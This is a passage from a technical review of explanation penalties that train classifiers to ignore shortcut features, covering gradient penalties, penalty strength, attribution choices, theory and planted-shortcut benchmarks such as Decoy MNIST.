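The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the examples, and the last is L2 regularisation of the parameters θ. The middle term is the explanation penalty, summed over examples and features. The g(n, d) in this term is an input gradient, which is the derivative of the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes with respect to feature d.

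The pneumonia model from the earlier sections (score = 2L + 2R + 3M, where M is the hospital mark) shows why the penalty uses log probabilities. With two classes, g is the feature's coefficient times 1 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. For the sick patient with p = 0.988, g for the mark is −2.93, which adds 8.6 to the penalty before multiplication by λ₁. The gradients of the probability itself and of the predicted class's log probability are both only 0.036, because a nearly certain prediction hardly moves when an input changes slightly. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over all classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

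A weakness of the same formula is that g is also zero when p = 0.5, so a model can lower the penalty by becoming less certain, without ignoring the mark. The cross-entropy normally prevents this.

Each example has its own mask, so the irrelevant region can differ between images. An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so people need to annotate only part of the data. In a toy image task, masks for 50 training examples (0.2% of the total) were enough to change which rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included masked examples.

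Ross and colleagues penalise gradients in irrelevant regions instead of enlarging those in relevant regions, for two reasons. Relevant gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. For example, if a lung is obviously diseased, making it slightly cloudier should hardly change the diagnosis, so a penalty that forced a large gradient there would make the model too sensitive. For an irrelevant feature, the right gradient is zero. Ross and colleagues also chose to penalise the features marked as irrelevant instead of deleting them, because human masks can be imprecise.

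### Why training needs second derivatives

To adjust a parameter, training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate twice. Take a network with a single hidden unit, whose score is v × h(wx). Its input gradient is

v × w × h′(wx)

and the derivative of this with respect to w is

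v × h′(wx) + v × w × x × h″(wx)

where h″ is the second derivative of the unit's activation function.

The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where it doesn't exist. Training still works because the first part of the expression remains, and Ross and colleagues used ReLU networks throughout. But the derivative then doesn't account for how switching a unit on or off would change the explanation.

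This procedure is called double backpropagation. The program works backwards through the network to get the input gradient, records that calculation, and then works backwards through the whole record. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) lists extra memory use and numerical instability among the drawbacks of double backpropagation, and instead calculates the derivatives during the forward pass.

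### How strong should the penalty be?

Suppose the hospital mark is +1 for every sick patient in the training data and −1 for every healthy one, and the score is w times the mark. The cross-entropy for each patient is then log(1 + e^(−w)), and a squared penalty on the score's gradient adds λw². Without the penalty, w grows without limit. The values of w that minimise the total are:

| λ | w | Probability given to the correct class |
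|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 50% |

If λ is too small, the model keeps nearly all of the shortcut. Even a large λ does not fully remove it, because the pull of a squared penalty weakens as w approaches zero. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a finite λ need not enforce the constraint exactly. The pull of an absolute penalty, λ|w|, stays constant as w shrinks, so w becomes exactly zero once λ reaches 0.5.

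In this example the model ends up guessing because it has no other feature to use. A network whose input also includes the lungs should switch to them, but it can end up guessing too if λ is too large. The cross-entropy then becomes negligible relative to the penalty, and the network can reduce the penalty of Ross and colleagues to zero by assigning equal probabilities to all classes. They observed random guessing when λ₁ was too high.

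Researchers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set. This can fail here because a validation set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcut, so accuracy may drop when the model stops using it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal. In their test, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference. They used λ₁ = 1,000 in most experiments.

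That number doesn't carry over to other data, since the size of the penalty depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, gradients become 255 times smaller and their squares about 65,000 times smaller. The penalty also depends on image size if it is summed over pixels. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) used a penalty on differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. It set λ to 0.01 for handwritten digits, 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

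The usable range of λ can also be narrow. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 93.0% without the penalty, 92.5% with λ = 0.0001 and 85% with λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01, the next value they tried, it did no better than chance.

The right λ also depends on the architecture. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared a penalty on attribution outside the object with the classification loss. Before it was multiplied by λ, the penalty ranged from about the size of the loss to a hundredth of it, and the gap was widest for vision transformers. A λ that balances the two terms in one network can therefore be far too small in another.

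The right penalty strength may vary even between diseases in the same collection of X-rays. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained classifiers for seven chest diseases with seven versions of a Grad-CAM penalty. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.25 to 1, the median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out. Stronger penalties evidently reduced accuracy substantially in a few cases but not in most.

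### Which attribution to penalise

Because input gradients are local, a penalty on them can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Several alternatives look further.

**Contextual decomposition.** Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use a method that splits the network's output into a part due to a chosen group of features, β, and a part due to everything else, γ. It works forward from the input, one layer at a time, and β and γ always add up to the layer's actual value. The usual rule for a ReLU unit is

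new β = ReLU(β)

new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Suppose the hospital mark contributes 3 to a unit and everything else contributes −4. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0, and the rule gives β = 3 and γ = −3. The input gradient for the mark is zero because the unit is off, so a penalty on input gradients has no effect here, whereas a penalty on β does. The 3 is debatable as an explanation, because removing the mark would not change the unit's output for this patient. But penalising β allows training to weaken a connection that could decide another patient's diagnosis.

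Rieger and colleagues use a softmax to turn the scores into proportions, then penalise the absolute difference between each group's score and a target, which is zero for a group that should not matter. Scoring groups also makes it possible to penalise features individually but not in combination. For instance, setting the target for single pixels to zero discourages a network from using colour but still allows it to use shapes. Training needs no second derivatives because the scores come from the forward pass.

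Integrated gradients measure a feature's whole contribution, so the penalty can use targets other than zero. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) penalise the squared distance between each word's attribution and a target value. They use this to neutralise words that name social groups and to make a classifier give more weight to toxic words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) similarly aligns a small text model's integrated gradients with scores from an outside source.

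The drawback is speed. Integrated gradients usually take 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, and according to Erion and colleagues, Liu and Avci found that training could take up to 30 times as long. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, reduce this cost by sampling. The attribution of feature i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (gradient for feature i at the point x′ + α(x − x′))

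where x is the input, x′ is a random training example that serves as the baseline, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. During training, a single random draw of x′ and α per example can be enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

Half the pneumonia model's training patients have the hospital mark. For a patient with the mark, a single draw gives an attribution of 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 if the baseline patient lacks the mark, and 0 if the baseline patient has it. The average is 1.5, the same as the SHAP value. However, the squares of the single draws are 9 and 0, which average 4.5, while the square of 1.5 is 2.25. With one draw, a squared penalty also penalises differences between baselines. This is harmless if the target is zero for a feature the model should ignore, but it would distort a penalty with any other target. Erion and colleagues used one baseline per image, 10 for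 gene data, and all 100 training examples for a small medical dataset.

The extra effort sometimes helps. A penalty on expected gradients improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, but the same penalty on input gradients did not help significantly. On handwritten digits, the two penalties did about equally well.

Grad-CAM takes less computation than pixel attributions because it needs gradients only back to the last convolutional layer. Rao and colleagues found that penalising attributions at a middle layer localised the pixel-level explanations about as well as penalising the pixel attributions directly, and training ran 1.7 times as fast. Fel and colleagues penalise the influence of a concept on the output, representing the concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. Under this penalty, a network that screens résumés can still represent an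 applicant's gender, as long as gender does not affect its score.

Penalising attention weights takes little compute, but Rieger and colleagues caution that attention is often not an explanation. In that case, altering the weights may not change what the prediction is based on.

A penalty must also specify which output to explain. Faruqui and Dubey compared class probabilities with logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Accuracy was similar, but penalties based on the difference between the two classes' logits put more of the heatmap inside the radiologists' boxes. They suggest this is because probabilities level off near 0 and 1, which weakens their gradients. When an image contains objects from several classes, explaining every class would require a separate backward pass for each, so Rao and colleagues pick one of those classes at random.

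### How to score the mismatch

Imagine an X-ray reduced to a strip of six cells. A radiologist has drawn a rough box over the first three, but the disease fills only the first. Two models produce these attribution maps, scaled so that the largest value is 1:

| | Cell 1 (box) | Cell 2 (box) | Cell 3 (box) | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused map | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
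| Spread map | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The common mismatch scores disagree about which map is better. In each case, lower means a closer match.

| Score | Calculation | Focused map | Spread map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error outside the box | Sum of the squared values outside | 0 | 0.18 |
| Absolute error | Average distance from 1 inside and from 0 outside | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Per-cell cross-entropy | Average of −log(value) inside | 1.54 | 0.15 |
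| KL divergence | Scale the box and the map to add up to 1, then average log(box ÷ map) inside | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Ranking loss | Total amount by which outside cells exceed inside cells | 0 | 0 |
| Share outside the box | Outside values ÷ all values | 0 | 0.19 |

The focused map is the better explanation, since nearly all of it lies on the disease. It scores better on squared error and on the share outside the box, because neither requires attribution to fill the box, but worse on absolute error, cross-entropy and KL divergence, which penalise cells inside the box that have little or no attribution. The ranking loss is the same for both maps, because in both, every cell inside the box scores higher than every cell outside it. The ranking loss is therefore suitable when the order of the features in the reference is reliable but the exact values are not.

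Rao and colleagues tested four of these scores as penalties. The share inside the box, which they call the Energy loss, gave the best results on the pointing game, as expected, since the pointing game measures what this loss optimises. Absolute error gave the best intersection over union. The effect of enlarging the boxes is more informative. Enlarging them by up to 50% hardly affected models trained with the Energy loss, whereas absolute error gave increasingly poor results. Per-cell cross-entropy had little effect on the maps, presumably because it does not penalise attribution outside the box.

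The scale of the coefficients also affects the squared gradient. Halving all the pneumonia model's coefficients reduces the squared gradient for the hospital mark by three quarters, although the mark is still as important relative to the lungs. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before applying their smoothness penalty. The share outside the box is also unaffected by scaling, but a model can reduce it by relying more on the lungs without relying less on the mark.

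A penalty must also be differentiable, which rules out scores such as intersection over union that first use a threshold to divide the map into highlighted and unhighlighted cells. A small change in a cell's value usually doesn't move it across the threshold, so the gradient is zero. Faruqui and Dubey's loss, as printed, has this problem because it is the share of highlighted cells outside the box. Yet that share rose when they gave the loss more weight. The share of total attribution inside the box also rose, so their program may have used the heatmap's actual values instead.

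*Batch-CAM* (Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, 2025) compared three scores for the penalty, namely absolute error, squared error and structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. The reference for each class was its average image, so nobody had to draw masks. Across three networks and two simple datasets, only 9 of 36 penalised models were more accurate than the corresponding unpenalised one. All the differences were below half a percentage point, and no score was consistently best.

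Some penalties have no target map and only constrain the form of the attributions. Erion and colleagues penalise differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, and between those of related genes. They also use a penalty based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to concentrate attribution on a few features.

### Finding another explanation without a reference

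If nobody knows which features are shortcuts, the penalty can still produce several models to choose from. Ross and colleagues call this procedure find-another-explanation:

1. Train a model without any masks.
2. For each training example, mark the features whose gradients are at least a fraction c of the largest one. Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
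4. Add the new model's most important features to the masks and repeat.

The procedure stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert then examines the models and chooses the one with the best explanations. The number of accurate models also roughly indicates how many ways there are to solve the task.

The toy image task has exactly two rules that separate the classes. In one class, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all have different colours; in the other class, neither is true. Ordinary training always found the corner rule. The second model used the top-middle rule. The third, trained with both rules penalised, had noisy explanations and did no better than guessing.

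The procedure also exposed planted shortcuts. Ross and colleagues combined breast cancer data with iris flower measurements that predicted the label in training, then removed the flower measurements from the test data. The first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner that predicted the label, the second model was already as accurate as one trained without patches, but by the last round some models had started using the patches again. On newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

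The result depends heavily on the cutoff c. In the pneumonia model, the gradient is 2 for each lung and 3 for the hospital mark, so each lung has 0.667 of the largest gradient. With c = 0.67, the first round flags only the hospital mark, and the next model should learn to use the lungs. With c = 0.65, it flags the lungs as well, leaving the next model with no useful features. If the first model happens to use the right features, the procedure will push later ones towards the shortcut, so the order in which the models appear doesn't show which one uses the right features.

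### Computing cost and stability

Rieger and colleagues timed three penalties on a small network for handwritten digits:

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |

Every penalty at least doubled the training time. Contextual decomposition used the most memory and was slower than input gradients, although Rieger and colleagues say it is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient-based methods. Its advantage appears when training changes only the last few layers of a network, because it needs no gradients for the frozen layers.

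Erion and colleagues dispute the broader claim. They repeated a skin cancer experiment by Rieger and colleagues but trained the whole network, and found that penalties on input gradients and expected gradients ran faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. They attribute the earlier result to the frozen layers, whose output Rieger and colleagues had computed in advance. Contextual decomposition also needs special rules for each type of layer and a separate forward pass for each group of features, which makes it impractical for scoring every pixel. Erion and colleagues accept that it is probably more efficient for a few groups in a partly frozen network, and in the journal version of their paper they describe it as suited to a different set of problems.

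Memory limits can also affect the results. Faruqui and Dubey had to train on only 12 X-rays at a time, partly because of the memory that Grad-CAM needed. In the skin cancer experiment, Rieger and colleagues could fit only 16 images in memory at a time with the input-gradient penalty, and higher learning rates produced invalid loss values. They therefore couldn't try many settings, which weakens their finding that this penalty made the classifier much worse. By contrast, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports that accuracy on skin images with the same kind of penalty stayed within about a point of ordinary training.

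The *Typology* also compares the penalties on pictures of clothing with a planted shortcut. The penalty on input gradients gave a test accuracy of 89.4 ± 0.4%, compared with 78.6 ± 4.0% for Grad-CAM and 76.7 ± 3.5% for contextual decomposition. The last two also varied far more between runs and reached only about 90% accuracy on the training images, compared with 98.7% for input gradients. They probably made it harder for the model to learn to recognise the clothes, as well as harder to learn the shortcut.

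## When should correcting explanations help, in theory?

Several models often fit the labels equally well, and a reference explanation can help to choose between them. A two-feature model is enough to show when this works and when it fails.

### A model with two features

Let x1 be +1 if a patient's lungs are cloudy and −1 if they are clear. Let x2 be +1 if the X-ray has a hospital mark and −1 if it doesn't. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 otherwise. The model computes

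w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

and the sign of the result is its diagnosis. Training minimises the squared difference between the result and y.

In the training data, both features always equal the label, so the loss for every patient is (w1 + w2 − 1)². Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always changes both coefficients by the same amount, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5). At a hospital that marks the healthy patients instead, x2 = −y, so the model outputs 0.5y − 0.5y = 0 for every patient and its predictions are no better than chance.

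The input gradient for the mark is w2, so an explanation penalty adds λ × w2² to the loss. The total loss is zero only at (1, 0), which gives the right diagnosis at both hospitals. The model in the previous section kept some of its shortcut at any finite λ because it had no other feature. This model drops the shortcut completely for any λ above zero, but slowly if λ is small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it fits the labels in about 10 steps but takes about 2,300 steps to reduce w2 from 0.5 to 0.05.

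Fixed loss weights would still leave the model at (0.5, 0.5), because the mark never contradicts the label in the training data.

The result of a penalty depends on the reference and on the data:

| Case | Coefficients | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after the mark reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 50% (guessing) |
| Penalty on the mark | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
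| Penalty on the lungs by mistake | (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Reference region contains both features | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 50% (guessing) |
| Lungs match the label 80% of the time, no penalty | (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Lungs match the label 80% of the time, mark removed | (0.6, 0) | 80% | 80% |

The first four models are equally accurate on familiar data, so an in-distribution test cannot show that the third has a bad reference. In the fourth case, the penalty does not discourage the shortcut because it lies inside the region marked as relevant, as a chest drain might lie inside a radiologist's box around the lung.

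The opposite mistake is to mask both features as irrelevant. The penalty then shrinks both coefficients equally, and the model's predictions are still no better than chance after the reversal. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested faulty masks on digits and skin images with planted shortcuts. Enlarging the masks until they covered useful features did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect.

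In the last two rows, the lungs are a less reliable guide than the mark. Removing the mark lowers accuracy by 20 points while the mark still matches the label. It improves accuracy only if the mark matches the label less than 80% of the time in later use. The model also switches abruptly from the mark to the lungs as λ rises. At λ = 1, the coefficients are 0.37 for the lungs and 0.39 for the mark, so the model still follows the mark whenever the two disagree. At λ = 1.2, they are 0.39 and 0.35, so it follows the lungs.

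Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions about other kinds of regularisation. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) studies invariant learning, which compares several data sources to find stable features, meaning those that predict the label in every source. In its experiments, out-of-distribution performance improved only when suppressing the shortcut preserved the stable feature. The stable feature began to degrade earlier with 256 examples per source than with 8,192. The theory in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) requires regularisation to penalise shortcut solutions more strongly than the part of the model that generalises.

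A second shortcut can make the correction harmful. Suppose a third feature, x3, also equals the label y in the training data. Without a penalty, each coefficient is 1/3. If only x3 reverses after training, the model's output is (1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3)y = y/3, which still gives the right diagnosis. Penalising only x2 changes the coefficients to (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the output is zero and doesn't favour either diagnosis. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but consider it mainly a failure to identify all the shortcuts.

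Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, likewise argue that penalising wrong reasons need not produce right ones. They add that the gradients of the label loss and the penalty can point in opposite directions and leave a network in a poor local optimum. The two-feature model has no such optimum, but deep networks can. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a triangle points up, then tested them on slices of triangles. With 10, 50 and 100 training images, the penalty of Ross and colleagues gave accuracies of 56.5%, 59.6% and 60.5%, compared with 56.1%, 71.3% and 67.3% for labels alone. These results show that the penalty can fail, but they don't show whether conflicting gradients were the cause.

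### How a reference can replace labels

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat the reference as a constraint that rules out candidate models. In the two-feature example, one labelled patient narrows the candidates to the line w1 + w2 = 1, and more patients do not narrow them further. Adding the constraint w2 = 0 leaves only one candidate.

In the general version, a mismatch score is zero if a model's explanation of an input satisfies the constraint. The allowed models are those whose average score is at most a tolerance τ. There are n labelled examples and k examples with explanation annotations, which don't need labels. Training picks the model that best fits the labels among those that meet the tolerance on the annotated examples. With high probability, its error on new data from the same source is at most

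error of the best allowed model + 2R + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the set of allowed models, which measures how well the best-fitting model in the set matches random labels on n examples. If R is large, a model can fit the training labels by luck, so a good fit is weak evidence of accuracy. A constraint helps by shrinking the set, which lowers R.

Annotated examples therefore help determine which models are allowed, and labelled examples help find an accurate one among them. With few annotations, a model can satisfy the constraint on those k examples and violate it elsewhere. The bound includes a margin for this, which shrinks as k grows. If the tolerance τ is too strict, it may exclude every accurate model, and if it is too loose, it excludes few models of any kind.

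For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate the gain when the reference gives the direction of the coefficients to within an angle τ, assuming inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. With 1,000 features and τ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their bound on R is a tenth of the usual one. Because R falls like 1/√n, achieving the same reduction without the reference would take about 100 times as many labels. With two features, it would take only about five times as many.

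A mask contains much less information than a direction. If it rules out half the features, the bound falls to 71% of its usual value, the same reduction as doubling the number of labels. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound improves on the usual one only if τ, here the allowed difference between the model's gradient and the reference gradient, is less than two thirds of the average weight available to each hidden unit.

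This theory covers only new data from the same source, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so it can't explain why a model would do better when the mark is reversed. The gain also disappears as the number of labels grows, because R approaches zero with or without the constraint, but the model still loses any accuracy that came from the good models the constraint excludes, such as the 20 points in the example.

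The reference doesn't have to be perfect, and even the best classifier may violate it. But the constraint on new inputs must be predictable from the annotated ones. A rule that an attribution must stay within a fixed range meets this condition automatically. Hand-drawn masks meet it only if some reasonably simple function could predict the mismatch score on unannotated images.

To enforce the constraint on new inputs, Pukdee and colleagues alternate between training two models. A teacher learns to satisfy the constraint while staying close to the student's predictions on unlabelled data, and the student then learns from the labels and the teacher's predictions. On two text datasets, the reference came from rough keyword rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. The method still beat the alternatives, including an ordinary explanation penalty, at most of the label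 counts they tried. On simulated data, the ordinary penalty also satisfied the constraint less well on new inputs.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A penalty on input gradients acts only at the training points, and a flexible model can satisfy it there while relying entirely on the shortcut. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and computes

x2 × (3 − x2²) / 2

This function is 1 when x2 = 1 and −1 when x2 = −1, so the model fits every label. Its gradient is 1.5 × (1 − x2²), which is zero at both points. The penalty is therefore zero for every training patient, yet the model is always wrong after the mark reverses. The function is steep between those points, but no training examples lie there.

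In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem for Gaussian processes, a flexible method for fitting smooth functions. They force the gradient for the shortcut to be zero at every training point and estimate how much the output can still change when the shortcut changes. They conclude that the change is reliably small only if the whole function is very smooth. For networks with one hidden layer, they relate the change to the size of the weights. L2 regularisation shrinks the weights, but it also weakens the network's response to useful features.

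In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) express the problem as an inequality. If only the background of an image changes, then

change in output ≤ G × distance + ½ × S × distance²

where G is the size of the background gradient at the training image, S is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and distance measures how far the background moves. An explanation penalty reduces G but not necessarily S. For the curve above, G = 0, S = 3 and the distance between the two values of the mark is 2, so the inequality allows a change of up to 6. The actual change is 2, enough to reverse every prediction.

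Chen and colleagues assume that the object alone determines the label, which excludes cases like the 80% example. They also assume that S is finite, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Their training method uses a greyscale copy of the image as the reference, which doesn't separate the object from the background. The inequality helps us understand the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that their method solves it.

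*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies the question for whole classes of functions instead of single models, and also measures their Rademacher complexity. The steep curve shows why the class matters. For a linear model, the gradient at one point determines the gradient everywhere, but for an arbitrary smooth function it determines almost nothing about distant points. The curve arose without any intent to deceive, but people can also build such models deliberately.

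### Perturbing the shortcut instead

Heo and colleagues prefer to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right label anyway. Their loss is

ordinary loss + α × (largest loss when the irrelevant features move by up to κ)

In the two-feature model, this also leads to (1, 0). For the steep curve, the result depends on κ. Moving the mark from 1 to 0.9 changes the output only from 1 to 0.99, while moving it to 0 gives 0 and moving it to −1 gives −1. The perturbations must therefore be large enough to reach the values that the shortcut will take later. Heo and colleagues' theory represents this requirement with a coverage gap, the greatest distance between any possible value of the shortcut and the nearest value at which the model still has a low loss. If the gap is zero, their bound on the change in output is also zero, without extra smoothing.

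Finding the largest loss exactly is usually infeasible, so Heo and colleagues try random noise, a gradient-based search for the worst perturbation, and interval bounds. Interval bounds pass a range of inputs through the network to get a range that is certain to contain the output, but they work poorly for large networks.

Random noise fails when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D shortcut features all equal the label and the one useful feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each shortcut, the useful feature gets a coefficient of K / (D + K). For K = 10, this is 0.91 with one shortcut but 0.09 with 100, because the noise largely cancels out when the model averages the shortcuts. A true worst-case perturbation would not cancel out, since it could move all the shortcuts in the same direction. But it is harder to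 find in high dimensions, so Heo and colleagues also combine the search with a gradient penalty.

The experiments used images of digits next to a decoy that revealed the label, plant leaves with a telltale background, and skin lesions with coloured patches beside many of the harmless ones. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Digits (%) | Leaves (%) | Skin lesions (%) |
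|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The leaf result shows only that the model relies less on the background, because the test replaced the background of ordinary images with a uniform colour. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%.

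The gradients on the digits support the claim about smoothing, since the gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, including the digit. With the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, which was 26% of the gradient on the digit. With interval bounds, the typical gradient on the decoy was much larger, at 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit.

Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient for the irrelevant features within a set distance of each training point. If the gradient is at most g throughout that region, moving a distance r within it changes the output by at most g × r. Small perturbations can be enough to detect the steep curve. Within 0.1 of x2 = 1, the curve's output changes by less than 0.02, but its gradient reaches 0.32.

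They also found that, with L2 regularisation at its usual strength, the methods that used it had nearly the same worst-group accuracy whatever share of the images had masks. They suspect that in much of the earlier work, the regularisation either did more than the explanation penalty to remove the shortcut or was necessary for removing it.

### Conditions for a gain

These arguments suggest that an explanation penalty should improve out-of-distribution accuracy under six conditions:

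1. The labels don't already determine which features the model will use, either because a shortcut predicts them too or because there are few of them.
2. In later use, the shortcut will be less reliable than the features that replace it.
3. The model can learn those features from the training data.
4. The reference excludes the shortcut but not the useful features, and there is no second shortcut for the model to switch to.
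5. The model also ignores the shortcut away from the training points, because it is smooth enough or because training perturbs the shortcut widely enough.
6. The penalty is strong enough, and training long enough, to remove the shortcut without also suppressing the useful features.

A shortcut keeps working on new data from the same source, so removing it brings no gain by itself. The reference can still reduce the number of labels needed, and this benefit should be largest when labels are scarce and the reference is precise.

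## Does it help when the training data contain a known shortcut?

Researchers usually test explanation penalties by planting a shortcut. They add a feature that reveals the label in the training data, mark exactly where it is, and then change or remove it in the test data. This design meets most of the conditions for a gain, so the penalties should do well.

### Patches, columns and words that give away the label

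The standard test is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made by adding a 4 × 4 pixel grey patch to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the brightness of the patch is 255 − 25 × the digit, so the patch is white for a 0 and nearly black for a 9. In the test images, the brightness is random. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary digits got 99.6% of the decoy training images right but only 55% of the test images. When Ross and colleagues penalised the network's input gradients in the patches, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

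Rieger and colleagues repeated the test, as did Zhang, Williams and Toni in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023). Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used pictures of clothing instead of digits in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* ran both versions. The table shows test accuracy with and without a penalty on input gradients.

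| Test | No penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Trained without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Ross and colleagues | 55 | about 96 | 96 |
| Digits, Rieger and colleagues | 60.1 | 99.0 | – |
| Digits, the *Typology* | 78.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Digits, Zhang and colleagues | 81.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Clothing, Schramowski and colleagues | 48 | 85 | – |
| Clothing, the *Typology* | 58.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

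The patch damages some networks much more than others, but the penalty repairs all of the damage in every case where there is a figure to compare with. The result is very consistent, but this is an easy case because the patch is small, separate from the object and always in a corner.

Penalising the wrong region works better here than rewarding the right one. HINT, one of the six methods in the *Typology*, encourages attribution to the relevant region but does not directly discourage attribution to the patch, so a network can rely more on that region and still use the patch. HINT raised accuracy to 96.6% on the digits but left it at 58.2% on clothing.

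The experimenter could also fix the problem without an explanation penalty. Schramowski and colleagues added copies of each training image with the same label but random values in the patch. One copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. In the *Typology*, such copies gave 98.9% accuracy on digits and 87.7% on clothing. This approach also works for models that are not differentiable, but someone has to decide what a realistic replacement for the shortcut looks like.

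Ross and colleagues built Iris-Cancer by combining breast cancer data with flower measurements. It has only 100 examples, so they averaged results over 350 random splits into training and test data. Without the penalty, accuracy was 92% when the test data included the four flower columns and 81% when it didn't. Penalised models had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without these columns. Here, too, it would be simpler to delete the four columns before training.

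Rieger and colleagues planted words in film reviews and penalised the words' contextual decomposition scores during training. When "text" marked the positive training reviews and "video" the negative ones, the penalty raised test accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%. When "the" and "a" were the markers, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%. In a third version, "he" and "she" marked the label in about 2% of the training reviews, and the penalty raised accuracy on test reviews containing these words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

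In the toy colour task, Ross and colleagues changed the rule that the network learned with only 50 masked images, as long as every training batch included some of them. Otherwise, they needed about 1,000, or 5% of the data. When the penalty covered every pixel except the four corners, the network also needed fewer labels. It reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But penalising only the corners, which forces the network to learn the harder rule, lowered accuracy when there were few training images.

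### When the shortcut is not in one place

A mask cannot separate a shortcut from a useful feature when they occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes.

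Rieger and colleagues then penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. A penalty on input gradients left it at 0.2%. A penalty on expected gradients gave 10.0%, but only because the network gave the same answer for every image. Even 31.0% is a poor score for recognising digits, and they point out that converting the images to greyscale would easily solve the task.

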